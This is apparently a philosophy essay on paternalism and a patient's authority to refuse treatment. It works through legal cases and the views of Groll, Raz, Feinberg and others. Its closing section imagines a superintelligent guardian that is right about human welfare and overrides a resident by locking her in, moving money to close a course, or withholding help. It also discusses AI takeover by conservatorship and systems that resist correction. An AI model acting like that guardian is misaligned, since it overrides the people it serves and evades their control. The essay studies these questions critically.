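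Incapacity is the other main limit. English law presumes that an adult can decide about her own treatment. She lacks capacity if an impairment of her mind leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the information relevant to the decision. A graver decision requires more capacity. While doctors are assessing a patient's capacity, they may treat her in her best interests.

Butler-Sloss warned doctors against treating a decision they dislike as evidence of incapacity. She accepted the evidence of a psychiatrist who thought that Ms B's doctors had started from her decision when they should have started from her competence. Ms B valued life on a ventilator less than they did, and this difference in values was not a failure to understand.

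These rules depend heavily on a single assessment. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision making capacity*, argue that adjusting the usual approach will not fix its problems, and that medicine needs to rethink both how it measures patients' autonomy and how this bears on who decides. That might change the outcome for patients with borderline capacity, but probably not for Ms B, whom the psychiatrist placed at the extreme upper end of competence.

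Other people's interests also limit a patient's authority. Robins accepted that the state may sometimes make people undergo medical procedures to remove a threat to the community's health. Butler-Sloss did not order Ms B's own doctors to switch off the ventilator. If they could not do it, they had to find others who would, and another hospital had already offered her a bed. Ms B's authority over her own body did not entitle her to make a particular anaesthetist carry out her decision.

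### When the doctor is right about more than survival

Shulman was probably right that the blood would save Mrs Malette's life, but he may still have been wrong about what was good for her. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that accepting blood forfeits their chance of resurrection and eternal life. If they are right, he gave her a few more decades of life but took away her chance of eternal life. He could not have known from his medical training that they were wrong.

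Ms B's doctors had better evidence about what was good for her, though it was drawn from other patients. A surgeon who specialised in spinal injuries testified that he had known patients who wanted to die soon after their injury and were later grateful that nobody had acted on their wishes. He thought Ms B needed up to two years' experience of rehabilitation before she could make an informed choice, but he conceded that nobody in his study had gone home still needing a ventilator. Butler-Sloss thought his requirement unrealistic, since people often have to make grave decisions without first experiencing the consequences. She also quoted the philosopher Kim Atkins, who argues that we cannot know objectively what it is like to be another person, however many facts we have.

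So both women could complain that their doctors did not know enough about what was good for them. To see whether they have any other complaint, suppose the doctors did know. Mrs Malette's church is mistaken about blood, and she then has twenty happy years that far outweigh her distress at the transfusion. After two years of rehabilitation, Ms B would have valued her life as much as the surgeon's other patients valued theirs. The doctors have excellent evidence for all of this and are reliable about such things.

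Mrs Malette can still say that she had refused, that it was her body, and that Shulman knew both. Her complaint would stand even if he had also been right about what God permits. She might be very glad of the twenty years she gained and still think he owed her an apology for giving her the transfusion.

Ms B's case is harder because the surgeon's patients were grateful not only to be alive but also that others had ignored their wishes. If Ms B came to feel the same, it would be odd for anyone else to insist that she had a grievance. But she might be giving up a complaint she was entitled to make, as people do when they forgive someone. Any later gratitude also could not have given her doctors permission in September 2001, when she was telling them to stop.

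### A doctor who admires her patient

An insult theorist might point to Robins's definition of battery as touching that offends a reasonable sense of dignity. On that definition, perhaps Shulman wronged Mrs Malette by insulting her, and the courts were protecting her from the insult.

Suppose the doctor on duty has known Mrs Malette for twenty years and thinks she has the best judgment of anyone in Kirkland Lake. The doctor asks her for advice about her own children and mortgage, and generally takes it. She has no doubt that the card states a considered decision, or that Mrs Malette reasoned carefully from her beliefs about scripture, but she doesn't share those beliefs. She thinks, correctly, that her friend will be much better off alive, and she gives her the transfusion.

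This doctor has committed the same battery as Shulman, although she does not look down on her patient. Her high opinion of Mrs Malette would be little comfort to Mrs Malette. Now suppose that a different doctor despises Mrs Malette's religion and thinks her a fool for holding it. He reads the card and does not give her blood. His opinion of her is insulting, but he commits no battery.

The insult theorist can answer that the admiring doctor's *act* is insulting, whatever she believes, because it treats her friend's refusal as if it did not count. That seems true. But if Mrs Malette had not been carrying the card, the doctor could have given her the same blood while she was unconscious without insulting her. The transfusion is an affront only because Mrs Malette had the right to refuse it and had done so. The insult to her dignity depends on her authority to refuse, so an explanation of the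 wrong has to start with that authority.

The encroachment view explains the case equally well. Robins wrote that a doctor who knows of a refusal may not overrule the patient "by substituting his decision for hers". When a decision concerns a person's own body, entering her domain and taking over her decision are usually the same act, so these cases give little reason to prefer one view to the other.

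### Counting a refusal and obeying it

The admiring doctor might protest that she gave her friend's wishes enormous weight. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains why this would not be enough. He imagines Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation but refuses it because he thinks it isn't worth the risk, which is small. If his doctor considers his refusal carefully, finds that the benefits outweigh it and operates, she still acts paternalistically.

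Groll then changes the ending. The doctor now decides that frustrating Bob's wishes would be so bad for him that he is better off without the tube. She tells him that she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob gets what he asked for because he asked for it, but Groll expects him to be annoyed, since the decision was not hers to make.

Suppose the tube would benefit Bob by 50 and overruling him would harm him by 60, so the doctor leaves him alone. If the benefit had been 70, she would have operated. Groll calls Bob's will *substantially* decisive for this doctor, because it determines the result when she works out what is good for him. It should have been *structurally* decisive, meaning that his refusal settles what she does and makes her calculation of his good irrelevant.

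A patient's will should not always be structurally decisive. Carl also needs a feeding tube and refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks, and believes that his doctor is conspiring against him. Someone else has to decide for Carl, and can only consider what is good for him. His wishes still matter to that decision, because forcing treatment on a frightened man may do him more harm than good, especially if the treatment needs his continued cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also thinks that a patient who falls short of competence may still have enough of an idea of how his life should go that getting his own way is part of his good. So the person deciding for Carl may rightly leave him without the tube because that is better for him, even though this was the wrong reason for Bob's doctor to give.

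A carer can also be paternalistic without acting against anyone's will. Groll points out that operating on Bob without his knowledge would still be paternalistic, even though Bob could not refuse an operation he didn't know about. This differs from an emergency in which the patient has left no instructions and cannot be asked, because Bob's doctor could ask him and chooses not to.

Groll compares demands with claims about facts. It makes sense to say, "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it," but not, "I know that what you say is false, but your saying it gives me a reason to believe it." Bob's refusal is a demand, not evidence about what is good for him, so his doctor can prove that the tube would be good for him without weakening the refusal.

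This describes how Bob's refusal works but doesn't explain why overriding it is wrong. Groll considers the answer that Bob simply has the right to decide, which he finds natural for medical treatment but less so for other cases. Eleanor, who owns a company, bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they unanimously oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and persuade her it would be good for them, though she doesn't think she needs their permission. Groll thinks Eleanor acts wrongly and Zella does not, yet neither treats her employees' will as settling the matter.

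Groll suggests that the difference lies in Eleanor's belief that her employees are likely to judge badly. That brings him close to the insult view and to the justified-belief objection. He acknowledges that carers are often justified in such beliefs and that most people still think their interventions wrong. He calls explaining why a hard question and does not try to answer it here. In the medical cases it seems better to keep relying on the right to decide, because Mrs Malette's complaint against the doctor who admires her does not depend on how likely the doctor thought she was to make mistakes.

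### Enoch on acting on a true belief

Groll's account of Bob's refusal draws heavily on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however good those are. In Raz's example, Ann is a banker who has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, even though it isn't evidence about whether the investment is sound.

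Enoch uses the same idea to explain how a carer with a true, well-supported belief can still do wrong. As van Oosterum reports, Enoch returns to the friend who wants to borrow money that he will probably spend on drugs. The lender can believe this without wronging his friend. But if he refuses the loan because of it, his friend can ask what business it is of the lender's. Enoch thinks that the friend's autonomy gives the lender an exclusionary reason not to act on the thought that refusing would be good for his friend.

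This explains how a doctor who is right can still wrong his patient. Shulman was free to believe that Mrs Malette would be better off with the blood and, if she had been awake, to tell her so and argue with her. But he was not free to give it to her, however true or well supported his belief was, because the objection is to his acting on it.

Exclusion cannot be the whole objection to the transfusion, however. Suppose Shulman had cared nothing for Mrs Malette's good and had given her the blood because it was about to expire and he hated waste. He would not have acted on the excluded reason, but he would still have committed battery, and most people would think it a worse one. He needed her permission to put anything into her veins. The exclusion explains only why "it was for your own good" cannot replace that permission. In the lender's case the exclusion is the only ground for complaint,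 since he needs nobody's permission to keep his money, which may be why the complaint against him seems so much weaker.

One can object to the carer's justification rather than the motive. On this approach, a person's good is normally a valid reason for doing something, but her refusal invalidates it. We remove the invalid reasons and see whether the others are sufficient, so we do not have to decide whether an act with several motives counts as paternalistic. Robins's judgment can be read this way. Setting aside Mrs Malette's own good leaves the two interests Shulman's lawyer appealed to: the state's interest in preserving life and the integrity of the medical profession. Robins agreed that both were real but held that neither was strong enough to justify forcing blood on her.

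Jonathan Parry defends a view of this kind, which van Oosterum discusses alongside Enoch's and Groll's. Parry thinks people have a moral power over the use of their own good, much as they do over the use of their bodies and belongings. On his view, Mrs Malette's refusal would mean that no one could use her own good to justify treating her.

### Van Oosterum's case against exclusion

Van Oosterum thinks both kinds of exclusion lead to too strong a conclusion. Most philosophers want to say paternalism is only a pro tanto wrong. But an exclusionary reason defeats the reasons it excludes, however strong they are, rather than being weighed against them.

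Van Oosterum illustrates the point with the case of Tom, who is competent and wants to kill himself over a rabbit. On Parry's view, Tom's refusal means that his own good cannot justify stopping him. His mother's grief might, but van Oosterum argues that the rescue would then no longer be justified in a paternalistic way. Parry therefore cannot say, as many people want to, that Tom's rescuers wrong him and that his own good makes this the right thing to do. Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious that reasons could belong to someone. The fact that the blood would save Mrs Malette is *about* her, but it is much less clear that it belongs to her as her purse does.

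Enoch and Groll object only to acting from a certain motive, so they can allow that Tom's good still counts in favour of the rescue. But their view has the odd result that somebody who pulls Tom off the bridge for Tom's own sake acts on a forbidden reason, while somebody who does it to spare Tom's mother does not. If Enoch and Groll reply that what Tom stands to lose sometimes outweighs his autonomy, they have turned autonomy into an ordinary reason. Raz himself warned that exclusionary reasons would lose what is distinctive about them if they had to be weighed against the reasons they exclude.

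Their best option is to limit the scope of the exclusion. In an example from Raz, Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience, but it does not excuse him from treating other people justly. Perhaps autonomy likewise excludes some facts about a person's good but not others. Van Oosterum tries several ways to separate them, including a threshold above which a loss is too great to exclude. He thinks any threshold would be arbitrary, because if death exceeds it, excruciating pain might too. And if other people set the threshold, the person concerned no longer decides how much pain or pleasure matters to her.

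The medical cases make the threshold look even less promising. Mrs Malette and Ms B stood to lose their lives, just as Tom does. A threshold low enough to let people rescue Tom would also let doctors transfuse Mrs Malette and keep Ms B on the ventilator. Since the potential loss is the same, any difference between the cases must come from what the choice means to the person making it.

Van Oosterum's own proposal allows for this. He would drop exclusion and weigh the reasons for interfering directly against the reasons for holding back, taking account of facts that strengthen or weaken either. A reason to help someone is stronger, for instance, if nobody else is there to do it. Tom has a long and possibly good life to lose, which strengthens the reason to stop him, and by his own standards his choice isn't very significant, which weakens the reason to leave him alone. An unconscious Jehovah's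 Witness is different, because van Oosterum thinks expressing a religious belief is a valuable exercise of autonomy. He allows that it may not be our business to save her life.

This gives plausible answers about both Tom and Mrs Malette, but it would protect some patients much less than the courts do. A woman who refuses blood because she finds the idea disgusting, or who will not say why, expresses nothing as valuable as a faith. Yet Butler-Sloss quoted an earlier English judgment that a patient's right to choose exists whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". A doctor who judges how valuable a refusal is before deciding whether to obey it treats the patient somewhat as Bob's doctor treated Bob.

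Van Oosterum's account of the wrong also has a problem. He says that the carer does wrong by acting for someone's good when there is a stronger reason to hold back. It follows that the carer does no wrong when the benefit is large enough to outweigh that reason. Paternalism would then be usually wrong rather than pro tanto wrong. If Mrs Malette's doctor was right about everything, the benefit of twenty happy years might outweigh the reason to hold back, and he would owe her no apology. Van Oosterum could avoid this by saying that she still has a complaint when the reason to hold back is outweighed, but he would then have a balancing view of sovereignty, like the one Feinberg rejected.

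### Why a refusal should exclude anything

Even if exclusion survives these objections, perhaps with a limited scope, it does not obviously explain the sovereignty view. On this account, Shulman could not appeal to Mrs Malette's good because her refusal excluded it. But the natural explanation of why her refusal had that effect is that it was her body, which is the claim the sovereignty theorist began with.

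In one of Raz's examples, Ann should not act on her assessment of an investment because she is tired and might get it wrong. The exclusion disappears if she sleeps well and looks at the figures again in the morning. A patient's refusal could likewise exclude the doctor's view of her good because doctors so often misjudge it, but that is Mill's argument from error again, and it lapses when the doctor is reliable. In Raz's other example, Colin may be wide awake and right that a school nearer his office would suit the family best, but he has promised not to decide on that basis. To explain why a refusal binds even a doctor who is right, a sovereignty theorist needs an exclusion like Colin's, but his arises from a promise, and Shulman had promised Mrs Malette nothing.

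The role of the patient's daughter also suggests that we must know who is entitled to decide before we can tell whose refusal excludes the patient's good, and we can't work that out from the idea of an exclusionary reason. The daughter told Shulman to stop and put it in writing, and her instructions were as clear as the card. Robins treated them only as confirmation of what her mother wanted, and declined to say what effect a relative's own refusal would have.

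Groll describes a dispute between Raz and Stephen Darwall. Raz thinks that authority can ultimately be explained in other terms, and his explanation is discussed under the example of the superintelligent guardian. Darwall argues that exclusionary reasons arise only where someone already has authority. If Darwall is right, we have to establish that Mrs Malette had authority over her body before we can say that her card excluded anything. The idea of exclusion still makes the sovereignty theorist's claim more exact. He can say that her refusal rules out appeals to her own good but not appeals to a threat to public health, and that a doctor who obeys her only because obeying is best for her has not yet recognised her authority.

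## The poisoned salt shaker and choices made in error

A woman at breakfast reaches for the salt and picks up a shaker of arsenic by mistake. Hardly anyone would say that a friend who knocks it out of her hand has wronged her, even though she is a competent adult, nobody is pressuring her, and what she puts on her eggs is her own affair. Feinberg (1986) uses an example like this in *Harm to Self*. He has to explain why the friend may act, because he also holds that no benefit to a person could justify overruling her within her own domain.

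His explanation is that the friend does not overrule the woman's choice. She chose to salt her eggs, and is about to poison them without knowing it. Mill describes a similar case, in which a man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river.

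Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, adds that the rescuer cannot be sure of this, since the man may want to fall in or have some reason to risk it. If he still wants to cross once he has heard about the danger, that is his business. Feinberg would also let others stop someone who is about to chop off his own hand, since hardly anyone in his right mind would choose that. But that person could in principle convince a tribunal that the choice was really his, and the tribunal should not ask whether it was wise.

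Feinberg thinks a nonvoluntary choice is no more a person's own than a choice somebody else made, so protecting her from it is like protecting her from other people. He can therefore approve of both rescues without weighing anyone's good against her right. But his view also makes how far a person's authority extends depend partly on whether her beliefs are true, and a carer may know more about that than she does.

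### What makes a choice voluntary enough

Feinberg lists the features of a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser is competent. Nobody is threatening her, exploiting a much stronger bargaining position or manipulating her by hypnosis or subliminal suggestion. She is not mistaken about her circumstances or the likely consequences of her options. She is not tired, drunk, enraged, in pain or short of time.

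Hardly any real choice has all these features, and Feinberg does not think it should. For example, people take aspirin because they have headaches, and boxing judges have a minute to decide. In a 1971 paper, he relied on Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice, which requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed powers of reasoning. He later decided that this standard was too demanding, because it would permit so much interference that soft paternalism would hardly differ in practice from hard paternalism.

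He therefore sets a higher standard when more is at stake. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, others may tell him but may not grab the knife. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, they must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. The standard is higher when serious injury is 50 per cent likely than when it is 20 per cent likely, and higher when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the person really chose it.

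This may look like a gradual move to hard paternalism, since the carer must consider how bad the outcome would be. Feinberg replies that the aim is still only to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or risk. The worse the harm, the more important it is to be sure they have chosen it. He refuses to raise the standard merely because a person's goal does not seem worth the danger, because that would replace her values with the carer's.

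But he thinks a choice is less voluntary if the person doesn't know about a much safer way to get the same thing. Others should tell her about it, and if she still prefers the dangerous way, they must let her go ahead, even if she cannot explain her preference.

High stakes can make the standard very demanding. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man wants to start taking heroin and believes he could stay on a steady dose, as people do with caffeine. Feinberg assumes this is false, so the choice is not voluntary enough. Even after the man learns the facts, he may know them only dimly. Feinberg suggests he might talk to addicts in their squalid rooms, or to people who have tried to give up. If he still wants the drug once he fully appreciates what it does, the choice is his.

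### What a better-informed carer would find

Feinberg does not discuss a carer who knows far more than the person he helps, so the following is an inference from his test. Such a carer is plausible. Hausman (2018) remarks in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* that a wise, well-informed and well-meaning older sibling could often make better decisions for almost anyone.

Suppose a woman makes 20 major choices as an adult, and 12 of them rest on factual errors. She takes a job with a firm that is about to close, buys a house with failing foundations, and refuses an operation because she thinks it is far more dangerous than it is. In each of the 12 cases she has a lot to lose and would choose differently if she knew the truth. A sensible friend would notice 4 of these errors, and so would consider 16 of her choices voluntary enough to leave alone. A carer who notices all 12 would consider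 only 8 voluntary enough, even though the woman is equally competent in both cases.

Feinberg could answer that the carer has taken nothing from her. If the 12 choices were not voluntary enough, that was always so, and the friend failed to notice. This answer is consistent, but it means most of the major decisions she thought were protected never were. Other people left her alone only because they knew no better, which is much the same protection that Mill's argument from error gave her.

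Feinberg sees part of the difficulty when he discusses gambling. If any false belief about the outcome made a choice nonvoluntary, every losing bet would have been nonvoluntary from the start, and we could not say that someone had gambled voluntarily until he won. The natural repair is that a gambler needs to be right only about the odds for his bet to be voluntary, because he knows he may lose and accepts that risk.

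But the odds depend on how much a person knows. Suppose a woman backs a horse because she thinks it has one chance in three, while a carer who has seen the vet's report knows it has one chance in fifty. She accepted the first risk, not the second. A carer who knew the result in advance would conclude that every losing bet was based on a mistake.

Mill's own limit on rescue has the same weakness. In the passage about the bridge, which Ben-Moshe (2023) quotes in *Internal and External Paternalism*, Mill says that if there is only a danger of harm and not a certainty, others may warn the man but not hold him back, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Most hazards are only dangers to ordinary observers, but many would be certainties to someone who could calculate which plank will break and when, and Mill's limit would no longer apply to them.

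Ben-Moshe proposes extending soft paternalism from mistakes about facts to some mistakes about values. Mr R., a 42-year-old rider, is paralysed from the neck down in a fall and needs a ventilator. A few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect it. He is competent, but two years earlier he had told his wife that his family mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the request does not reflect who he really is. Ben-Moshe argues that refusing it for now could count as soft paternalism, because it protects him from a choice that is not fully his own.

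As safeguards, Ben-Moshe adds that the doctors should know Mr R. well and talk with him at length, and that if he still wants to die after having time to come to terms with the accident, they should accept that this may be what he really wants. Even so, a carer who understood people's deepest values better than they did could find errors in choices that involved no factual mistake. If 3 of the woman's remaining 8 choices conflicted with values she had long held, only 5 of the 20 would be safe. Feinberg would probably resist this step, since he thinks people can voluntarily act out of character.

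### Arneson's two fronts

Arneson describes Feinberg as opposing both hard paternalists and hard antipaternalists. Hard paternalists would override even voluntary choices for a person's own good. Hard antipaternalists think others should never restrict a competent adult's choice if she makes it without coercion and it does not wrongfully harm anyone who has not consented. They would protect her choice even if it rests on ignorance or muddled thinking.

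Feinberg compares persons to nations. This favours the hard antipaternalists, since a nation may govern itself by delusion. To justify stopping people when they are mistaken, he therefore has to qualify their sovereignty. The only reason he can give for doing so is that a mistaken choice may not really be the person's own. He cannot appeal to the obvious reason, that hard antipaternalism gives too little weight to what happens to people, because he also lets people ruin their lives as long as they do so voluntarily enough.

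Arneson doubts this too. A man who impulsively races his car along a winding road in the fog may be acting in character, and he may be indignant if anyone interferes. Feinberg can partly accept this example, because he says that some people prefer impulse and risk to prudence, and that choices expressing such a temperament are voluntary even if nobody would call them rational. But if a bridge ahead collapsed an hour ago and the driver does not know, his temperament explains why he did not check the road, but it does not show that he chose to drive into a river.

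Feinberg wants to appeal to self-determination against hard paternalists, but he has already limited it, and Arneson calls what remains "personal sovereignty lite". Feinberg's case then depends on the line between choices that are just voluntary enough and choices that just fall short, and Arneson thinks this line cannot support it. A person can have an excellent life through good luck without ever choosing very carefully, or make one well-considered choice after another and, through bad luck, have each lead to disaster.

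The better informed the carer is, the harder it becomes to distinguish Feinberg's position from hard paternalism. Whenever the woman's choice would turn out badly because she is wrong about the facts, both would let the carer step in. They would still disagree about people who knew the facts and cared about different things. That disagreement is important, but Feinberg's test would still protect far less of her life than talk of sovereignty suggests.

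### Telling her the facts

Feinberg's best reply is that the carer should tell her what he knows and then let her choose. If people welcome correction on simple matters of fact, as Feinberg assumes, most of the 12 choices need no interference. Suppose she changes her mind about 7 of them when she hears the facts. In 2 others she accepts what the carer says but goes ahead anyway, perhaps taking the job at the failing firm because she would enjoy even six months there. These 9 choices are now as well informed as the original 8, bringing the total of informed choices to 17.

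In the other three cases she listens to the carer but does not believe him. Feinberg's example of a doctor and patient seems to imply that the carer may then override her. Mr Roe asks Dr Doe for a drug, and the doctor refuses because it would harm him. If Roe replies that he wants the pleasure and will accept the harm, Feinberg is inclined to let him have the drug, unless the risk is so unreasonable that it casts doubt on whether his choice is voluntary. But if Roe insists the drug is harmless, Feinberg thinks the state should back the doctor, because Roe doesn't believe the drug is harmful and so isn't choosing to take something harmful.

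The sister who wanted to invest in her friend's restaurant is in a similar position to Roe. She had read the accounts and heard her brother's warning, but she still wrongly believed that the restaurant would survive. Her brother seemed to be a hard paternalist because she had seen the evidence. But if she also had to draw the right conclusion from it for her choice to be voluntary, he was a soft paternalist, and Feinberg has no objection to his purpose.

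Mrs Malette's refusal of blood shows how much this rule would permit. If her church was mistaken about what happens to people who accept transfusions, her refusal rested on a false belief and could have killed her. A doctor who knew that the church was wrong could then say that her refusal was not voluntary enough. The courts did not reason this way. English law requires that a patient be able to understand and weigh the relevant information, not that she reach true conclusions.

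That suggests a different rule, on which she has the final say once she has heard and understood the facts, whether or not she believes them. All 20 choices are then hers, and she makes 3 serious mistakes that the carer could have prevented. The rule gives a plausible result for Mrs Malette, but not for a diner who is told that the shaker contains arsenic, doesn't believe it and keeps using it. Most people would take it away from her again. Her case differs from the sister's because a chemist could soon settle the question, so the friend need only keep the shaker until then. Nobody could prove to the sister that the restaurant would fail until it had failed.

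Telling people the facts can also be intrusive. Cohen describes an example about motorcyclists from Jason Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, in a review of the same title. Feinberg thinks that a law requiring riders to wear helmets is hard paternalism, but that the state may require them to take a safety course and then let them decide for themselves. Hanna replies that some riders do not want to take the course. If the state may impose it on them for their own good, it is hard to see what is especially objectionable about paternalism. If it may not, requiring the course is as objectionable as requiring the helmet.

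The carer would have to deliver 12 such courses, and Feinberg's remarks about heroin suggest that some of them would be harrowing. Feinberg could avoid Hanna's dilemma by having the carer offer the facts instead of imposing them. If the woman knows that the carer has information about the house and says she would rather not hear it, she has accepted the risk of being wrong. Cohen describes someone who might do this, who does not want to fail but would rather be free to fail than be managed. But people can decline information without realising how much it matters, and a carer who knows that the roof will fall in may doubt that the woman understands what she is declining.

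### Fixing the standard at ordinary knowledge

Another reply is to count only the mistakes that an ordinarily well-informed person would notice. The woman then keeps 16 of her 20 choices, however much the carer knows.

Some of what Feinberg says supports this. He thinks we can judge whether a choice is voluntary against different backgrounds, depending on our purpose. One of his examples is a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence and could leave after one more if he joined a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with a free person's choice, his agreement is hardly voluntary. But if we take his imprisonment as given and ask only whether anyone has drugged, threatened or deceived him, it may be voluntary enough. We could similarly take ordinary human ignorance as given, since everybody has to make choices with it.

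The drawback of judging voluntariness by ordinary knowledge becomes clear if we change the poison. Suppose the shaker contains a substance that looks and tastes exactly like salt. No ordinary person has heard of it, and only the carer knows that it is deadly. By the standard of ordinary knowledge, the diner's choice is voluntary enough, so the carer may not knock the shaker out of her hand. But the diner doesn't want to be poisoned any more than she did when the shaker held arsenic. Feinberg's reason for stopping her was that she was not doing what she meant to do, and that remains true however many people would have made the same mistake.

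We could perhaps distinguish mistakes about what one is doing from mistakes about how it will turn out, but the distinction depends on how we describe the act. The diner does not know that she is eating poison, while the sister knows that she is investing in a restaurant. But Mill's man also knows that he is crossing a bridge, and is wrong only about what will happen when he does. We could say that he does not know he is crossing a bridge that will collapse, but then the sister does not know she is investing in a restaurant that will close. Feinberg himself notes that an act can be voluntary under one description and involuntary under another.

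A better distinction is that the sister has considered the possibility of failure and accepted it, whereas the man on the bridge has not thought about falling. This explains why she has a stronger claim to be left alone, but it does not settle the matter, because she underestimates the risk. If she thinks the chance of failure is 30 per cent and her brother knows it is 95, she has accepted a much smaller risk than the one she is taking.

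### Protecting every uncoerced choice

Hard antipaternalism avoids these problems because it does not require a person to be right about anything. On this view, all 20 choices are hers because she is a competent adult and nobody is coercing her, so a better-informed carer cannot reduce their number. Few philosophers accept this view. Arneson tried to defend something close to it in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), but later wrote that his defence had not been very consistent or successful. Begon calls its implications implausible because it seems to forbid stopping the man on the bridge.

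A hard antipaternalist might avoid this problem by applying the rule that lets doctors treat unconscious patients. If there is no time to ask someone, and she would almost certainly consent, others may act on that assumption until she can speak for herself. The friend may then knock away the arsenic, and the stranger may seize the man on the bridge, because both can reasonably presume permission from the people they rescue. This justification doesn't depend on those people's choices falling outside their authority. The brother could not rely on it, because a refusal defeats the presumption and his sister had already told him what she wanted.

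This seems to me the best of the replies, since it explains both rescues without making anyone's authority depend on how much she knows. It gives a better-informed carer little extra room to intervene, because he can usually ask. But it lets people act on their mistakes after a warning. The woman makes her 3 serious errors, Roe gets his drug, and the diner who laughs at the warning may eat her eggs. If nobody warns the woman about any of the 12 errors, she makes all of them, and a hard antipaternalist needs a further reason to say that a carer who kept quiet did wrong.

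Begon discusses a less absolute alternative from Steven Wall, on which a person's rights over her choices are stronger the more autonomous those choices are. A mistaken choice would still have some protection, though less than a well-informed one. Snatching the shaker from the laughing diner would therefore still infringe a weak right of hers. If she is about to die, that right would hardly count against saving her, while the sister's would count for more because she had thought about her decision. Begon objects that we would still need to say when a choice is autonomous enough for the strongest protection. That is a problem if the strongest protection is absolute, but less so if every degree of protection is weighed against other considerations.

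### Foreseeing the effects on others

Superior knowledge could also shrink a person's domain even if she made no mistakes. Feinberg includes in it only decisions that chiefly affect the person who makes them, and a carer who could trace every consequence might find very few of those. Suppose he foresees that 15 of the woman's 20 choices will leave somebody else worse off. If that were enough to take them out of her domain, only 5 would remain.

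Telling her the facts would not solve this problem. If she learns that her choice will injure a neighbour and makes it anyway, her choice is voluntary but doesn't concern only her. A carer who stops her for the neighbour's sake isn't acting paternalistically, so she has no complaint about paternalism that his reasons would have to outweigh.

Feinberg replies that only *direct* effects on others count. Like Mill, he would not punish anyone merely for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. The bachelor who drinks alone every evening affects other people only indirectly. Feinberg admits there are borderline cases, as there are between night and day, but thinks the distinction is still usable.

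Whether it withstands a carer with perfect foresight depends on what "indirect" means. If indirect effects are those too distant or uncertain to take into account, a carer who knows exactly what they are will have less reason to ignore them. But Feinberg's examples suggest that effects can be indirect for another reason. The bachelor who neglects his talents merely withholds a benefit, and whether he saddens his colleagues or leads them astray depends on how they feel about his life and what they decide to do with theirs. A carer's ability to predict these effects doesn't change that. If 11 of the woman's 15 choices affect others only in these ways, foresight removes only the other 4 from her domain.

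Feinberg also says that the bachelor's drinking creates no substantial risk of harm to other people, but a carer might know of such a risk. If the carer can foresee that the man will fall asleep one night with a pan on the stove and set fire to the flat upstairs, the neighbours' safety is a reason to interfere that night, but not to take away his whisky for the rest of the year.

The reading on which only direct effects count is harder to accept when the indirect effects are serious. For example, the carer might know that a young colleague will copy the bachelor, start drinking at lunch and lose his job. On Feinberg's view, the bachelor may go on drinking, because the colleague makes his own decision to drink. The carer can warn the colleague, but if he ignores the warning, he will lose a job that the carer could have saved by locking up the bachelor's whisky.

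## The superintelligent guardian that is right about human welfare

No human carer could foresee every kitchen fire and every lost job. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms people in almost every field that matters. In a hypothetical case, such a system looks after the residents of a city, aims to make their lives go well, and makes no mistakes about what is good for them.

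One of the residents is Nora, a 41-year-old hospital doctor who plans to give up medicine and train as a concert pianist. The guardian has told her that she will never play well enough to earn a living, that by fifty she will be poor and miss her patients, and that staying in medicine would give her a much better life. She believes all of this and still wants to go. Under Feinberg's test, a better-informed carer can often argue that a person's choice isn't voluntary enough, but the guardian can't argue this about Nora because she knows the facts. The guardian is also right about which life would be better for her, by whichever standard of welfare is correct.

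The guardian might do any of three things:

1. On the morning she is due to resign, it locks her front door and keeps her inside until the conservatoire has given her place to someone else.
2. It foresees her plan a year before she thinks of it. It happens to be the conservatoire's main donor, and it moves its money elsewhere so that the only course for students over thirty closes.
3. She asks it for piano lessons before her audition, and it refuses because with its help she would get in.

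This case assumes that the guardian is reliable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that current interpretability methods identify individual features inside a model but do not explain its decisions, and that it is still unknown whether anyone can make a system accept correction once it can resist.

### Harm and wrong in the writing on AI

Some writers on AI object to this kind of care because they think it would make people's lives worse. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect puts the whole species under a conservatorship, in which a guardian legally manages the affairs of someone who can't. People let it choose their dinners, jobs and partners because it chooses better, and they gradually lose the ability to choose for themselves. Krook calls this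 loss of autonomy a harm that no reward can adequately compensate for. He compares these people to the "happy slaves" described by defenders of American slavery, and argues that nobody in captivity is truly happy.

This is a claim about harm, and it fits badly with Krook's premise. If nothing could make up for losing autonomy, a system that took it away would not be acting in people's best interests. Krook can answer that the system takes nothing, because people hand their decisions over. But then a system that cared about them would sometimes refuse to decide for them, to keep them in practice at deciding for themselves. That refusal would itself be paternalistic on Shiffrin's definition, like the refusal to help with the shelves.

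*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on checking whether AI models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a sample question on whether it would really be bad for superintelligent systems to take over human affairs, given that they would probably make better decisions. The answer marked as good is that flourishing typically involves agency and self-determination, and that people's values differ too much for there to be a single best solution. The first point is again about harm. The second implies that no guardian could simply be right, so it does not help Nora, whose guardian is right.

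Other writers come closer to claiming that unwanted care wrongs the person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a person's preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and when doing so unjustifiably infringes her liberty. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, which is a separate question from who knows most about it.

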